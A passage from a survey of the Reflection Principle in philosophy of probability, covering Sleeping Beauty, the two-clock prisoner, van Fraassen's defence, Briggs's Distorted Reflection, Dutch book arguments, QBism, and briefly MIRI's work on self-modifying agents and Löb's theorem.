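One could dispute that she should change her mind on arrival. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that people should keep beliefs that their earlier evidence supported, even when their present evidence no longer does. Otherwise they would foreseeably become less accurate, and a bookie could exploit them with simple bets. In Shangri-La, this rule would let the mountain traveller remain certain of heads, and her case would no longer conflict with Reflection. But a traveller who came by sea has the same apparent memories, and if she reasoned that she had been certain of the mountains on the way and should stay certain, she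 would be wrong. The rule works only for someone whose earlier certainty was real, and neither traveller can tell by introspection whether hers was.

### Sleeping Beauty

In the best-known case, the person loses track of the date. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000) gives the standard version. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday. If a fair coin lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking, they give her a drug that makes her forget it. She knows the plan. Elga asks what her credence in heads should be when she first wakes up.

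On waking, she knows that she is in one of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. Elga argues that they are equally probable. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, because they would seem exactly the same to her. The two tails situations are therefore equally probable. If she learned instead that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the researchers could toss the coin after the Monday waking without changing anything that matters, and 1/2 is the right credence in heads for a fair coin that is yet to be tossed. The two Monday situations are therefore equally probable too. Since the three probabilities must sum to 1, each is 1/3, and so her credence in heads should be 1/3.

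On Sunday, however, her credence in heads is 1/2, and she is already certain that on Monday it will be 1/3. If P₀ gives probability 1 to "P₁(heads) = 1/3", then supposing this to be true changes nothing, and Reflection reduces to

P₀(heads) = 1/3

which contradicts her Sunday credence of 1/2. The expectation form fails too, because the expected value of a credence she is sure will be 1/3 is 1/3.

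Elga points out that Beauty learns nothing unexpected on Monday, and that the researchers give her the drug only after that waking. The case would therefore defeat even a version of Reflection limited to people who expect no new information and no mental mishap. Elga explains the change in her credence in heads by her position in time. Her credence did not depend on the exact time on Sunday, but it does on Monday, because heads would be impossible if the day were Tuesday.

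In 2001 David Lewis defended the rival answer that her credence should stay at 1/2. He argued that only new relevant evidence changes a rational person's credence and that waking up gives Beauty none. This answer is consistent with reflection, but it has another odd consequence. If heads has probability 1/2 and the two tails situations split the rest equally, then on learning that it is Monday she should raise her credence in heads to (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet.

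Monton's *Sleeping Beauty and the forgetful Bayesian* (2002) gives a counterexample to Lewis's premise. Fred wakes in a windowless room after a very long sleep, and his clock reads 11 a.m., so he is confident that it is light outside. He then drops the clock and forgets whether it read a.m. or p.m. He should now be less confident that it is light, although he has lost evidence and gained none.

The answer 1/3 has a strange consequence of its own, which Joseph Halpern describes in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (2004). Suppose the coin has a 99 percent chance of landing heads, and the researchers wake Beauty once after heads and 9,900 times after tails. By Elga's reasoning, she goes to sleep almost certain of heads and wakes up 99 percent confident of tails, though she always knew she would wake.

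Betting does not settle the question. Christopher Hitchcock found a set of bets that guarantees a loss to someone who keeps a credence of 1/2, and Halpern replied with a set that guarantees a loss to someone who changes to 1/3.

| Ticket | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Against 1/2:** on Sunday, $15 for $30 if tails | −$15 | +$15 |
| At each waking, $10 for $20 if heads | +$10 | −$20 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |
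| **Against 1/3:** on Sunday, $15 for $30 if heads | +$15 | −$15 |
| At each waking, $20 for $30 if tails, counted once | −$20 | +$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

In Hitchcock's set of bets, Beauty pays for two tickets if she wakes twice. In Halpern's, she buys a ticket at each waking, but the experimenters settle only one at the end. Beauty should act as though tails were twice as likely as heads if she wants to be right at as many wakings as possible, but not if she wants to be right in as many experiments as possible.

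Philosophers still disagree about what the case shows. Schwarz argues that the answer depends on whether norms of rationality link a person's beliefs at different times. If they do, 1/2 is the most plausible answer, and if not, the answer is 1/3. Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, argues that a standard Bayesian framework can represent the problem, and that when it does so correctly, the answer 1/3 satisfies the standard principles.

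### The prisoner with two clocks

Arntzenius's 2003 paper also contains a case without drugs, which he credits to John Collins. A prisoner has two clocks in his cell. Both run at the right speed, but clock A starts at 6 p.m. and clock B at 7 p.m. He knows exactly one is right and gives each a probability of 1/2 of being the right one. The jailer has also tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, the light in the cell will go out at midnight, and if tails, it will stay on.

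The prisoner's credences when it is really 11:30 will depend on which clock is right. If clock A is right, the clocks will read 11:30 and 12:30, and the light will be on. He won't know which time is correct, but he can rule out that it is 12:30 and the coin landed heads, because the light would then be off. Three equally probable possibilities remain: clock A is right and the coin landed heads, clock A is right and it landed tails, or clock B is right and it landed tails. His credence in heads will therefore be 1/3, and so will his credence that clock B is right. If clock B is right, the clocks will read 10:30 and 11:30. Neither clock will have reached midnight, so the light will give him no evidence, and both credences will still be 1/2.

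At the start of the evening, his expected credence in heads at 11:30 is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12, although his present credence is 1/2. Reflection fails more dramatically for the question of which clock is right. His 11:30 credence in clock B will be 1/3 only if clock A is the right one. So

P₀(clock B is right | P at 11:30 (clock B is right) = 1/3) = 0

where Reflection requires 1/3. Yet the prisoner remembers everything and makes no mistakes.

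### Van Fraassen's reply

Van Fraassen thought that many supposed counterexamples fail because General Reflection requires only that a person's present opinion lie within the range of opinions she foresees having. If she expects misleading evidence, overconfidence or vagueness, that range widens and the requirement becomes easier to meet. Other examples involve beliefs that are less likely to be true if one holds them, such as the belief that one is modest. He dismissed these as resting on badly constructed concepts. Sentences that refer to their own probability cause more serious trouble.

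Ulysses and the woman who is certain she has taken LSQ need a different treatment, because each foresees only one later opinion, and it is far from their present one. Van Fraassen begins with death. Someone who expects to be dead next week expects to have no opinions to defer to then, so she satisfies Reflection trivially. The same goes for a coma or severe brain damage. He then extends this to disability, as when a person talks in her sleep, repeats what a torturer dictates or acts on a hypnotist's suggestion. She may sound convinced, but van Fraassen does not think she is expressing her opinions. On this account, LSQ and the Sirens' song produce behaviour that only resembles belief.

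In 1988, Richard Jeffrey proposed restricting Reflection to changes of mind that the person herself considers reasonable. Van Fraassen rejects this because it revises the principle, and he wants to defend it. He says Reflection was always about genuine opinions, so the pathological cases need no exception.

For cases in which the person remains in control, van Fraassen appeals to integrity. If a colleague asks whether you will steal from the department's cookie fund, you say no, rather than estimating the probability from what you know of people like you. He thinks you should answer in the same way when asked whether you will form your opinions irrationally, as in his story of the scientist with the dietary deficiency. Christensen had also imagined someone who might come to believe that he was the Messiah. Van Fraassen replies that this person need not promise never to reach that conclusion,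 only not to reach it on insufficient grounds.

Together, these points create a dilemma for any counterexample. Either the person will control her opinions, and so should commit herself now to managing them well, or she will not control them, and so will have no genuine opinions for Reflection to cover. Patrick Maher objected that anyone who wanted to satisfy Reflection would then have a reason to take a drug that made her sure which horse would win. Van Fraassen answered that a person who regards a way of changing her mind as bad is already committed not to use it.

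He did not claim that everyone must live up to this. People can expect to neglect their opinions, as they can expect to cheat on their taxes, and he thought some irrationality is normal and even permissible. He suggested ranking violations of Reflection by severity and began the technical work of doing so.

### How well the reply works

The disability defence is fairly convincing for LSQ itself but less so for milder impairments. Maher's main example is a man who is sure that after ten drinks he will be overconfident about his driving, and who regards the overconfidence as his own. Van Fraassen calls this unrealistic, since nobody is completely sure what drink will do, and it sometimes makes people gloomy. But Reflection itself still binds a man with precise credences, so the counterexample needs only that he *might* become 95 percent confident of driving home safely. His current credence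 that he will drive home safely, conditional on his becoming that confident, should not be 95 percent.

People also often expect to hold opinions that are distorted but still their own. Someone who says "I'll think you did it on purpose when I'm angry, and I'll be wrong" still counts the angry judgment as an opinion. If van Fraassen excludes every such state, his defence comes very close to Jeffrey's revision, since both let a person decide in advance which later credences count.

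Van Fraassen argues that forgetting should make opinions vague. He changes Talbott's dinner example to a breakfast croissant and says that in a year he should have a definite opinion about how often he used to eat croissants, but none about any particular day. His later credence would cover the whole interval from 0 to 1, so any present credence would lie within it. The underlying idea is sound, because if opinions were plain beliefs, a forgetful person would go from "I had a croissant" to "I had a croissant or something else", which follows from the first belief. The problem arises when the forgetful person has a precise credence.

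He also argues that a person who rejects Reflection here must either treat her later opinion as irrelevant, in which case he sees no point in forming it, or give it some other weight and laboriously adjust her credences to fit. Talbott can accept the first option, because a credence of 0.1 will be useful next year if he has to guess what he ate, even though it is useless to him tonight.

Monton uses a story to show another defect in the vague opinion. A year later, van Fraassen discovers that a stalker has been filming him, and finds a reliably dated video of himself eating the croissant. He should become confident that he ate it. The standard way to model a vague opinion is as a set of precise credence functions, each of which is conditioned on the new evidence. But at least one function in the set gives the croissant a probability of 0 and another gives it 1, and conditioning cannot change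 either value, so his opinion would still range from 0 to 1 after he watched the video. Van Fraassen had devised another updating method that can raise a probability from zero, but it works only when the new evidence had a prior probability of zero, and being filmed by a stalker was very unlikely but had a probability above zero.

Monton also constructs a reply that van Fraassen could give to the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday she knows what day it is, and on Monday she does not, so in a sense she has forgotten. If she knew it was Monday, her credence in heads would be 1/2, and if she knew it was Tuesday, it would be 0. So perhaps on waking she should have a vague opinion that covers everything from 0 to 1/2. Her Sunday credence of 1/2 falls just inside this range. Elga's argument does not rule this out, because he assumes that she has a single precise credence. But the same difficulty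 returns when she learns that it is Monday. Her credence in heads should then be 1/2 by Elga's reasoning or 2/3 by Lewis's, and conditioning will not remove the 0 from her range. Monton accepts the answer 1/3 and concludes that Reflection should not be a norm where forgetting is involved.

Neither defence works for the traveller to Shangri-La. She is fully in control of her opinions when she arrives, so she is not disabled. If her later opinion were vague, its range would include her present certainty of heads, but it is hard to see why she should be vague about a coin she knows to be fair.

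The prisoner does satisfy General Reflection, since his present credence of 1/2 in heads is at the top of the range from 1/3 to 1/2. But he violates Reflection, so van Fraassen's derivation of it from the general principle must go wrong somewhere. The derivation assumes that the later self will always value a certain conditional bet at zero. Suppose the prisoner has such a bet on clock B, with r = 1/3. He wins 2/3 of a dollar if clock B is right and loses 1/3 if it is wrong, but only if his credence in clock B at 11:30 is 1/3. When the clocks read 11:30 and 12:30, he knows that his credence is 1/3, but not that it is 11:30, so he can't tell whether the bet is on. He thinks there is a 2/3 chance that it is on, and in that case clock B is wrong, so the bet is worth −2/9 to him. When the clocks read 10:30 and 11:30, it is worth −1/6. At the start of the evening it is also worth −1/6 to him,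 which is within the range but is not the zero that the derivation requires.

### Remembering everything and knowing the time

Halpern shows that the General Reflection Principle holds if the agent has perfect recall and the system is synchronous. He models a situation as a set of complete histories, each with a probability, and describes what the agent knows at every moment of each history. The agent has perfect recall if her current state of information always encodes the whole sequence of states she has been through. The system is synchronous if she always knows what time it is.

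The proof uses the evidence partition again. At any later time, say noon tomorrow, an agent who knows what time it is will be in exactly one state of information, and the possible states divide the histories into groups that do not overlap. Because she forgets nothing, her credences at noon will be her present ones conditional on the group she is in. As with the medical test, her present credence in any event in the history of the world is then an average of her possible noon credences, so it must lie within their range.

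The proof fails if an agent lacks perfect recall, even if she always knows the date. Halpern describes an agent who sees a coin land heads and knows that in a year she will have forgotten the result. Her credence in heads is 1 now, but she foresees that it will be 1/2, so her present credence is outside the range of her foreseen future credences.

If an agent does not know the time, her possible states of information may no longer form a partition. At 11:30, the prisoner may see one clock reading 10:30 and another reading 11:30, with the light still on. He is certain to see this at some point in the evening, whichever clock is right and however the coin landed. This observation therefore can't belong to a set of possibilities of which he will learn exactly one.

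Whether General Reflection holds then depends on how the agent spreads her credence over moments. One rule divides each history's probability among the moments in it that the agent cannot tell apart. Beauty's credence in heads then stays at 1/2. Halpern proves that with this rule and perfect recall, the agent's present credence is still some weighted average of her possible later ones, even if she does not know the time. But the weights need not be the probabilities of the evidence. For the prisoner's credence in heads, 1/2 gets all the weight and 1/3 gets none. The other rule gives every such moment the full probability of its history, then rescales the total to 1. This yields Elga's 1/3, and General Reflection fails.

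Halpern prefers the first rule partly for this reason, so his result alone cannot persuade someone who already accepts 1/3. Arntzenius suggests that the prisoner distrusts his later beliefs. Halpern replies that the prisoner should trust every later belief that he can recognise when he has it, but that he cannot recognise "the belief I have at 11:30".

A small change to the story supports this. Suppose the prisoner knows that clock A gives the true time but doesn't know whether the jailer goes by clock A or by clock B, which is an hour ahead. At 11:30 he will see nearly the same things as before. There is a 1/4 chance that the coin landed heads and the jailer uses clock B. In that case the light will already be off, and his credence in heads will be 1. Otherwise the light will be on and his credence in heads will be 1/3. His expected later credence is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, the same as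 his credence at the start of the evening.

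## The conditions under which Reflection holds (2007–2023)

The patient awaiting a test result satisfies Reflection, but the woman who may have taken LSQ violates it, as she should. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) explains the difference by deriving a restricted form of the principle from the probability axioms and some assumptions about what the agent expects to happen.

### The derivation

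Let E₁ to Eₙ be the lessons an agent might learn, each with positive probability. The usual idea of an evidence partition combines two assumptions. We separate them here because they fail in different counterexamples.

- Partition: exactly one of the lessons is true, and she will become certain of exactly one.
- Truth: she is certain that the lesson she accepts will be the true one.
- Conditioning: she is certain that her later credence in A will be her present credence in A conditional on the lesson she accepts.
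- Introspection: she is certain what her present conditional credences are.

Now take any number r that she thinks her later credence in A might be.

1. List the lessons for which P₀(A | Eᵢ) = r. By Introspection, she is certain which lessons are on the list.
2. By Conditioning, her later credence in A will be r if she accepts a lesson on the list, and not otherwise.
3. By Partition and Truth, she will accept a lesson on the list exactly when one of those lessons is true. She is therefore certain that "my later credence in A will be r" and "a lesson on the list is true" are either both true or both false, so she can swap one for the other in any calculation.
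4. By Partition, the lessons on the list do not overlap, so their probabilities add up. With each sum running over the list,

P₀(P₁(A) = r) = Σ P₀(Eᵢ)

P₀(A and P₁(A) = r) = Σ P₀(A | Eᵢ) P₀(Eᵢ) = r × Σ P₀(Eᵢ)

5. Dividing the lower line by the upper one gives P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r, which is Reflection.

Suppose someone will learn one of four things about a die roll: that it is "one or two", "three or four", "five", or "six". Let A be "the roll is even". Her later credence in A will be 1/2 exactly when she learns one of the first two. For her, then, "my later credence will be 1/2" is equivalent to "the roll is four or lower", and half of those numbers are even.

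The first step of the proof requires introspection, which is easy to overlook. If the agent were unsure whether P₀(A | E₁) was 0.4 or 0.5, she could not say whether E₁ belonged on the list for 0.5.

### Which assumption each case breaks

Briggs uses the derivation to sort the counterexamples. The cases in which someone loses track of time need the Partition assumption as well.

| Case | What fails |
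|---|---|
| LSQ, if it distorts her reasoning | Conditioning |
| LSQ, if it gives her false evidence that she can fly | Truth |
| The forgotten spaghetti dinner | Conditioning |
| The traveller to Shangri-La | Conditioning |
| The man who will be overconfident after ten drinks | Conditioning |
| Sleeping Beauty | Partition |
| The prisoner with two clocks | Partition |

Luc Bovens described a less clear case, in which a scientist at a small university believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. If she expects her confidence to be 1 percent by then, Reflection requires her to lower it now. Bovens thought this was wrong, because expecting contrary evidence is different from having it. But the scientist expects true evidence and a sound response to it,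 so all the assumptions hold, and Briggs concludes that she should follow Reflection. This seems right, because the record of other scientists is evidence she already has, and it bears on how far she should trust her own results.

Briggs adds a case in which whether Reflection applies depends on how the person regards the change. An agnostic is thinking of enrolling at a university where the professors hold that people may choose what to believe. She is 90 percent confident that if she goes, she will come to believe in God. Reflection does not apply if she thinks the university would ruin her judgement. It may well apply if she thinks she would learn to notice evidence she has been missing, in which case the prospect of being persuaded should affect her confidence in God's existence now.

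### Expecting to be wrong by a certain amount

Hardly anyone is certain that she will condition on true evidence. Briggs therefore offers a formula, Distorted Reflection, for people who have doubts:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D

Here D is how much the agent expects r to exceed the credence her true evidence would support. D is negative if she expects to be underconfident, and it can vary with r.

In Briggs's worked example, taken from Patrick Maher, a magician called Persi will announce how a fair coin has landed. There is a 90 percent chance that he knows, and otherwise he will guess, so if he says "heads", the probability of heads is 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95. But Persi is so persuasive that his listener will become certain of whatever he says. For r = 1, D is therefore 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and her present credence in heads, given that she will be certain of it, should be 0.95.

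The answer is the same if Persi talks faster when he is guessing and she fails to take this into account. He says "heads" fast one time in ten, and her evidence then supports a credence of only 0.5. The other nine times he says "heads", it supports certainty. Her expected error is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.05. The correction can therefore be the same whether she is sure to make a small error or has a small chance of making a large one.

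The LSQ case shows how large the correction can be. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that a voice from the clouds will truthfully tell the woman something that justifies a credence of 0.99 that she can fly. On any other evidence, the right credence is 0.001. If she takes LSQ, she will believe she has heard the voice whether or not she has. If there is an even chance that her drink contains the drug, her credence that she can fly, given that she will be 99 percent confident of it, should be about 0.003. If the chance of the drug is also one in a thousand, it should be about 0.5, because a real voice and a drugged drink are then about equally likely explanations of her confidence.

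D can also be zero for someone who expects to make serious mistakes, if she expects them to cancel out. Green and Hitchcock defended Reflection by describing a mildly idealised person who thinks himself as likely to overrate his evidence as to underrate it. Briggs replies that this person satisfies the principle by lucky coincidence. He has no useful information about which way he will err, whereas most people know something about their own biases.

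Distorted Reflection follows from the probability axioms alone, so nobody with coherent credences can violate it. Briggs compares it to Bayes's theorem, which also expresses a hard-to-judge quantity in terms of easier ones. The formula does not determine how likely it is that someone has put LSQ in the woman's drink.

### Incoherence and self-doubt

Van Fraassen's bets still guarantee a loss for anyone who violates Reflection, however sensible her reasons. Briggs explains that a person can face a sure loss without being incoherent. It is incoherent to believe both that it is raining and that it is not raining, but someone who believes that she holds such a contradictory pair of beliefs is doubting herself. Her belief about herself does not contradict her beliefs about the weather, even though she must be wrong about either the weather or her own mind.

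Self-doubt can guarantee a loss even at a single moment. Suppose the racegoer thinks there is a one in ten chance that she has mispriced her tickets by valuing a ticket on "Red or Blue wins" at $10 more than separate tickets on Red and on Blue together. She will pay $1 for a side ticket that returns $10 if she has made this mistake. If her prices are in order, she loses the $1. If she has made the mistake, she collects $10, but the bookie can take it back by selling her the joint ticket and buying the two separate ones from her. She is $1 down in both cases.

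Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt by taking the bets that the agent's actual credences support and asking what they would pay in other possible worlds, including worlds where her credences are different. If she loses in all of them, she is incoherent. Suppose that in the original horse race, the racegoer's later credence in the horse will not in fact be 1/3. Her actual credences then give her no reason to sell the ticket against the horse for $2/3. In a world where her later credence is 1/3 and the horse loses, the tickets she bought in the morning for a total of $47/60 would pay $1 and $1/12, a profit of 30 cents, so the bets show only self-doubt. Someone who fails to condition, however, loses money on the bets against her in every world that counts, provided that she cannot be mistaken about her evidence. Briggs concludes that failing to condition is incoherent, while violating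 Reflection is only suspecting that one will fail to condition, which may be reasonable.

Anna Mahtani pointed out a weakness in this test. Briggs considers only worlds where the agent's evidence is true, because the agent cannot be mistaken about it. Suppose the racegoer's evidence is her own later credence, and she is always right about it. The test then excludes the worlds in which she made a profit, and so counts her as incoherent. But a woman on LSQ may know exactly how confident she feels, and that does not make her earlier distrust of that confidence incoherent.

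### Why neither principle entails the other

Van Fraassen had argued that anyone committed to conditioning must accept Reflection, and that Reflection supports conditioning. Weisberg (2007), in *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge*, argues that neither principle entails the other.

Conditioning concerns how a person's credences actually change, and Reflection concerns how she expects them to change. Suppose the woman at the party thinks her drink may contain LSQ, but it is only lemonade. She conditions perfectly all evening, although she violated Reflection when she arrived. A man may satisfy Reflection because he is certain that he will condition, then wake up the next day and change his mind for no reason. According to Briggs, Weisberg shows that van Fraassen confused the opinions a person might actually reach with those she thinks she might reach.

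One can derive Reflection from Conditionalization by assuming that the agent is certain she will condition and, in Weisberg's version, also certain that she will later know her own credences. Weisberg considers such assumptions about introspection poor, and concludes that the two principles express quite independent norms.

### Bets between people who can be mistaken

In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (*Noûs*, 2023), Michael Rescorla uses the fallibility of introspection to argue that the Dutch book argument for conditioning does not extend to Reflection. He leaves open whether the argument for conditioning itself succeeds. He points out that van Fraassen's bookie must find out the racegoer's later credence. If it is 1/3 but the bookie thinks otherwise, he will not buy back her ticket against the horse, and she will make 30 cents if the horse loses.

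Van Fraassen could reply that the agent will surely know her own credence, and that it is fair for the bookie to know whatever she knows. Rescorla denies that she must know her own credence. For example, a defence lawyer who is almost sure of his client's guilt may convince himself that he is less sure. Rescorla therefore allows the agent and the bookie to be wrong about her credence, as long as they make the same mistake.

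The bets against someone who fails to condition still work after this change. Suppose someone's credence in A given E is 0.8, but her credence in A would be 0.6 if she became certain of E. Today the bookie sells her, for 80 cents, a $1 ticket on A that he will refund unless E is true. Later he buys an identical refundable ticket from her for 60 cents. If she is certain of E by then, she thinks 60 cents is fair. If she is certain that E is false, she expects the sale to be refunded, so she will accept any price. If E is true, she loses 20 cents whatever she and the bookie believe, and a side bet made today spreads the loss over both cases.

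The same method fails against someone who conditions but violates Reflection. Let E be "my later credence in the horse will be 1/3". If the racegoer becomes certain of E and conditions on it, her credence in the horse becomes 1/4, since that was her credence given E. She now values the ticket against the horse at 75 cents, so she will not sell it for 67. She is also wrong about her own credence, which she is certain is 1/3.

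Rescorla concedes, for the sake of argument, that there may be a good Dutch book argument against a person who violates Reflection, is always right about her own credences and rules out any possibility of error, but he doubts that such people exist. Yet someone who is only very likely to be right about her own credences is still very likely to lose money, so his reply removes little more than the certainty of the loss. It also does not explain why distrusting LSQ is sensible.

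Van Fraassen answered in the same issue of *Noûs*, in *Reflection and conditionalization*. He grants that Rescorla's results have value but defends principles that Rescorla rejects. He also notes that the literatures on Reflection and on Dutch books overlap but are distinct. In his view, forming opinions must meet practical requirements, including coherence at any one time and a policy for updating. This is close to his position in 1995, when he asked what a person could consistently endorse as her own policy.

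### A later self as one expert among others

If a person should defer to her later self only when she expects it to have true evidence and respond to it well, does it matter that the later self is her own? Haim Gaifman had already described the general case in the 1980s. He defined an expert as anyone whose credence you would adopt on learning it, such as a good weather forecaster. That you should trust experts is trivial by this definition, but Reflection is the substantial claim that your later self is always one of them.

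Adam Elga's "Reflection and Disagreement" (2007) treats the later self as one kind of advisor. Ordinary deference fails if you know something the advisor does not. Elga describes a "guru", whose judgement you trust completely but who may lack some of your information. You should believe what the guru would believe if she also had your extra evidence. This rule handles forgetting. Next year, Talbott's credence that he had spaghetti tonight will be 0.1. If his later self were reminded of the plate in front of him tonight, that credence would be close to 1, so his credence tonight should be close to 1 too. The rule does not help with the drug LSQ, which damages the later self's judgement.

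Hedden goes further and defends a thesis he calls impartiality, on which your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times bear on what you should believe now in the same way as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. A later self deserves deference for the same reason another person would, because they have more evidence and reason well from it. Hedden supports impartiality with uniqueness, the thesis that any body of evidence makes exactly one state of opinion rational. If uniqueness is true, rational people can disagree only because their evidence differs, and it doesn't matter whose evidence it is.

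Briggs rejects this kind of comparison when Christensen makes it, because inference and planning require a person's earlier and later selves to fit together better than two strangers would. Spohn's *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023) instead argues against uniqueness. Nobody has said convincingly what the one rational starting point is, and Spohn thinks that centuries of scepticism suggest nobody will. If several starting points are reasonable, a well-informed neighbour may weigh the evidence by standards I do not share, whereas my later self will normally have kept mine. That gives my later self a practical advantage over most other people, but it does not give personal identity any authority of its own, since a twin with my standards would do just as well and I may lose those standards myself.

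### Reflection as a test of learning

The counterexamples assume that a person who discovers she violates Reflection must fix this by changing her present credences. Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack reject this assumption in *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence*. They consider a man who thinks that if he drives home drunk tonight, the chance of an accident is 1 in 100, but who knows that by then he will put it at 1 in a million. He can decide not to drink, or he can give his keys to a friend, which leaves the conflict in place but prevents him from acting on it. Similarly, they say that Christensen's husband and wife with the joint account should try to agree, and that either may give way.

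Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, develops this into a positive account. A violation of Reflection shows that a person cannot regard the change she expects in her credences as a rational response to new information, but it does not settle what she should do about it. Ulysses, for example, violates Reflection and is right to think that the Sirens will make him irrational.

This account also covers changes in credence that do not come from conditioning. Someone who glimpses a piece of cloth in poor light may become more confident that it is green without being able to state any proposition she has learned. An hour's thought can have a similar effect. Brian Skyrms called this "black-box learning". The derivation of Reflection from an evidence partition does not apply to it, so Huttegger argues for Reflection from accuracy instead.

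He starts with a squared penalty like Goldstein's, counting the truth as 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false. The person who reads evidence backwards thinks A has a probability of only 0.4 if her later credence is 0.6. In that case, the expected penalty for a credence of 0.6 is

0.4 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.28

If she changed the 0.6 to 0.4, it would be

0.4 × (1 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.4)² = 0.24

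The correction requires no information beyond the later credence. So she now expects her later self to make worse use of its information than it could. If Reflection holds for every possible later credence, nobody can expect to gain from such a correction. Huttegger proves the same result for a large class of penalties, those for which a person always expects a lower penalty for her own credence than for any other fixed number.

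So someone who cares only about the truth and thinks she will pursue it as well as she can must satisfy Reflection. Huttegger accepts that forgetting then counts as a kind of epistemic irrationality, though it may be sensible to tolerate it, given what it would take to remember everything. Spohn's view seems more natural to me. He calls forgetting "arational" because it breaks no rule of reasoning.

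Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, asks when a change of mind could, at least in principle, have come from learning a proposition. Huttegger extends a theorem by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell to show that this is possible exactly when the earlier credences are a weighted average of the possible later ones. Suppose the person looking at the cloth has a credence of 0.5 that it is green, and will end up at either 0.7 or 0.3. We can invent a proposition G, with a probability of 1/2, such that green has a probability of 0.7 if G is true and 0.3 if it is false. The glimpse then changes her credence exactly as learning whether G was true would have, even if she has no words for G. If the possible later credences were 0.7 and 0.6, no weights would average them to 0.5, and no evidence partition could explain the change.

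Passing this test does not prove that someone will learn anything. The person who reads evidence backwards passes it if we consider only her credence in A.

### Looking backwards

Spohn's own proposal deals with the changes that Reflection leaves out. When a person has forgotten something, she should defer to her earlier self:

P₁(A | P₀(A) = r) = r

It would be odd to say, "I've forgotten when I'm seeing the dentist. I'd guess Wednesday, but I think that yesterday I was sure it was Tuesday." Spohn combines the idea that a person should defer to her past state in such cases with van Fraassen's principle, which has her defer to her future state. Under the resulting rule, she defers to whichever of the two states she considers superior and ignores the inferior one. She judges this herself, although others may argue with her about it. The two states cannot defer to each other unless nothing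 has changed.

The rule is complete only if every change of opinion is either for the better or for the worse. Spohn argues that this is so because truth is the only standard for judging opinions. Mixed changes are a difficulty. For example, someone might learn that she is meeting the president on Friday and at the same moment forget that she had promised the time to the vice president. Spohn treats this as two changes, one good and one bad.

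He has no general rule for a series of changes. If a person will first forget some things and then learn others, she can neither adopt her final opinion now nor ignore it. She has to ask what she would think if she learned the new things without forgetting the old ones. Elga's guru rule gives the answer when only her memory is impaired. Spohn sees a similar problem when someone reasons carefully from good evidence and then hears that a lack of oxygen may be affecting her mind. She should trust the evidence but not necessarily her conclusion, and returning to her earlier opinion would discard the evidence.

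### Reflection in quantum theory

Supporters of QBism also use Reflection in physics. They hold that a quantum state expresses its user's degrees of belief about what will happen when she acts on the world. Fuchs and Schack apply the expectation form of Reflection to someone who plans two measurements in a row.

Suppose a physicist is certain that a photon would pass a test for diagonal polarisation if she ran it now. But she plans to test first whether the photon is horizontally or vertically polarised, and she knows that after either result, her credence that it will pass the diagonal test will be 1/2. Her present credence that it will pass that later test should therefore also be 1/2. Physicists usually calculate this number by assigning the photon a "decohered" state, and many explain decoherence as a physical process in which the surroundings disturb the system. According to Fuchs and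 Schack, the decohered state only sums up what the physicist now expects to believe after the horizontal–vertical test.

Matthew Weiss's dissertation *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) still gives Reflection this role. Weiss derives it from bets, first for a gambler who is certain what her later credence will be and then for one who is not. Weiss treats Reflection as binding even though no such argument forces her to update by conditioning. The averaging rule assumes she will make the intermediate measurement. If she skips it, quantum theory requires a different rule, which QBists regard as a further condition of coherence. Under that rule, the physicist who skips the horizontal–vertical test should be certain of a diagonal "yes".

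## Agents that reason about their own proofs and probabilities (2012–2015)

The arguments for Reflection so far all assume logical omniscience, but someone who expects to learn by thinking is not logically omniscient. Suppose a woman plans to spend the evening working out whether a certain 60-digit number is prime. She expects to learn either that it is prime or that it is not, but one of these contradicts axioms of arithmetic that she already accepts, so coherent credences would give it probability zero.

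The derivation of Reflection also assumes that the agent knows from the start what her later self will conclude from each thing she might learn. In Huttegger's argument from accuracy, an hour of thinking can count as learning, but this argument too assumes that she starts with coherent credences.

Between 2012 and 2015, researchers at MIRI and their collaborators looked for a theory of self-trust that did not need this assumption. The agents they studied are programs that can rewrite their own code, and so must decide whether a later version would be safe to run.

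### The Vingean principle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle" (2013). They proposed the Vingean principle, named after the writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge, under which an agent must reason about a more intelligent successor in general terms, without working out what the successor will do. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a survey by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that this is because an agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor.

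The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue were in this position. They could not have predicted its moves in every situation, or they would have been world-class players themselves. But they knew from its code that it was trying to win. A chess player deciding whether to think for another minute has the same kind of knowledge about herself. The article *Vingean reflection* points out that she cannot say now what her further thoughts will be, but she would not bother to continue if she expected them to aim at losing.

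The standard method for planning a series of choices violates the principle. It starts from the last choice, finds the best action in every situation that might arise, and works backward to the present. The first version of the agent would therefore have to compute everything its later versions will do. Fallenstein and Soares turned to agents that act on formal proofs, because a proof can establish a general fact about a program without running it. They did not expect real agents to act only on proofs, but considered formal proof the best available model of abstract reasoning.

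### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory that includes basic arithmetic, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is about when T can vouch for its own proofs:

If T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T proves A.

So T can prove that its proofs of A are reliable only when it can already prove A. The argument uses a self-referential sentence L, constructed so that T proves L equivalent to "if T proves L, then A".

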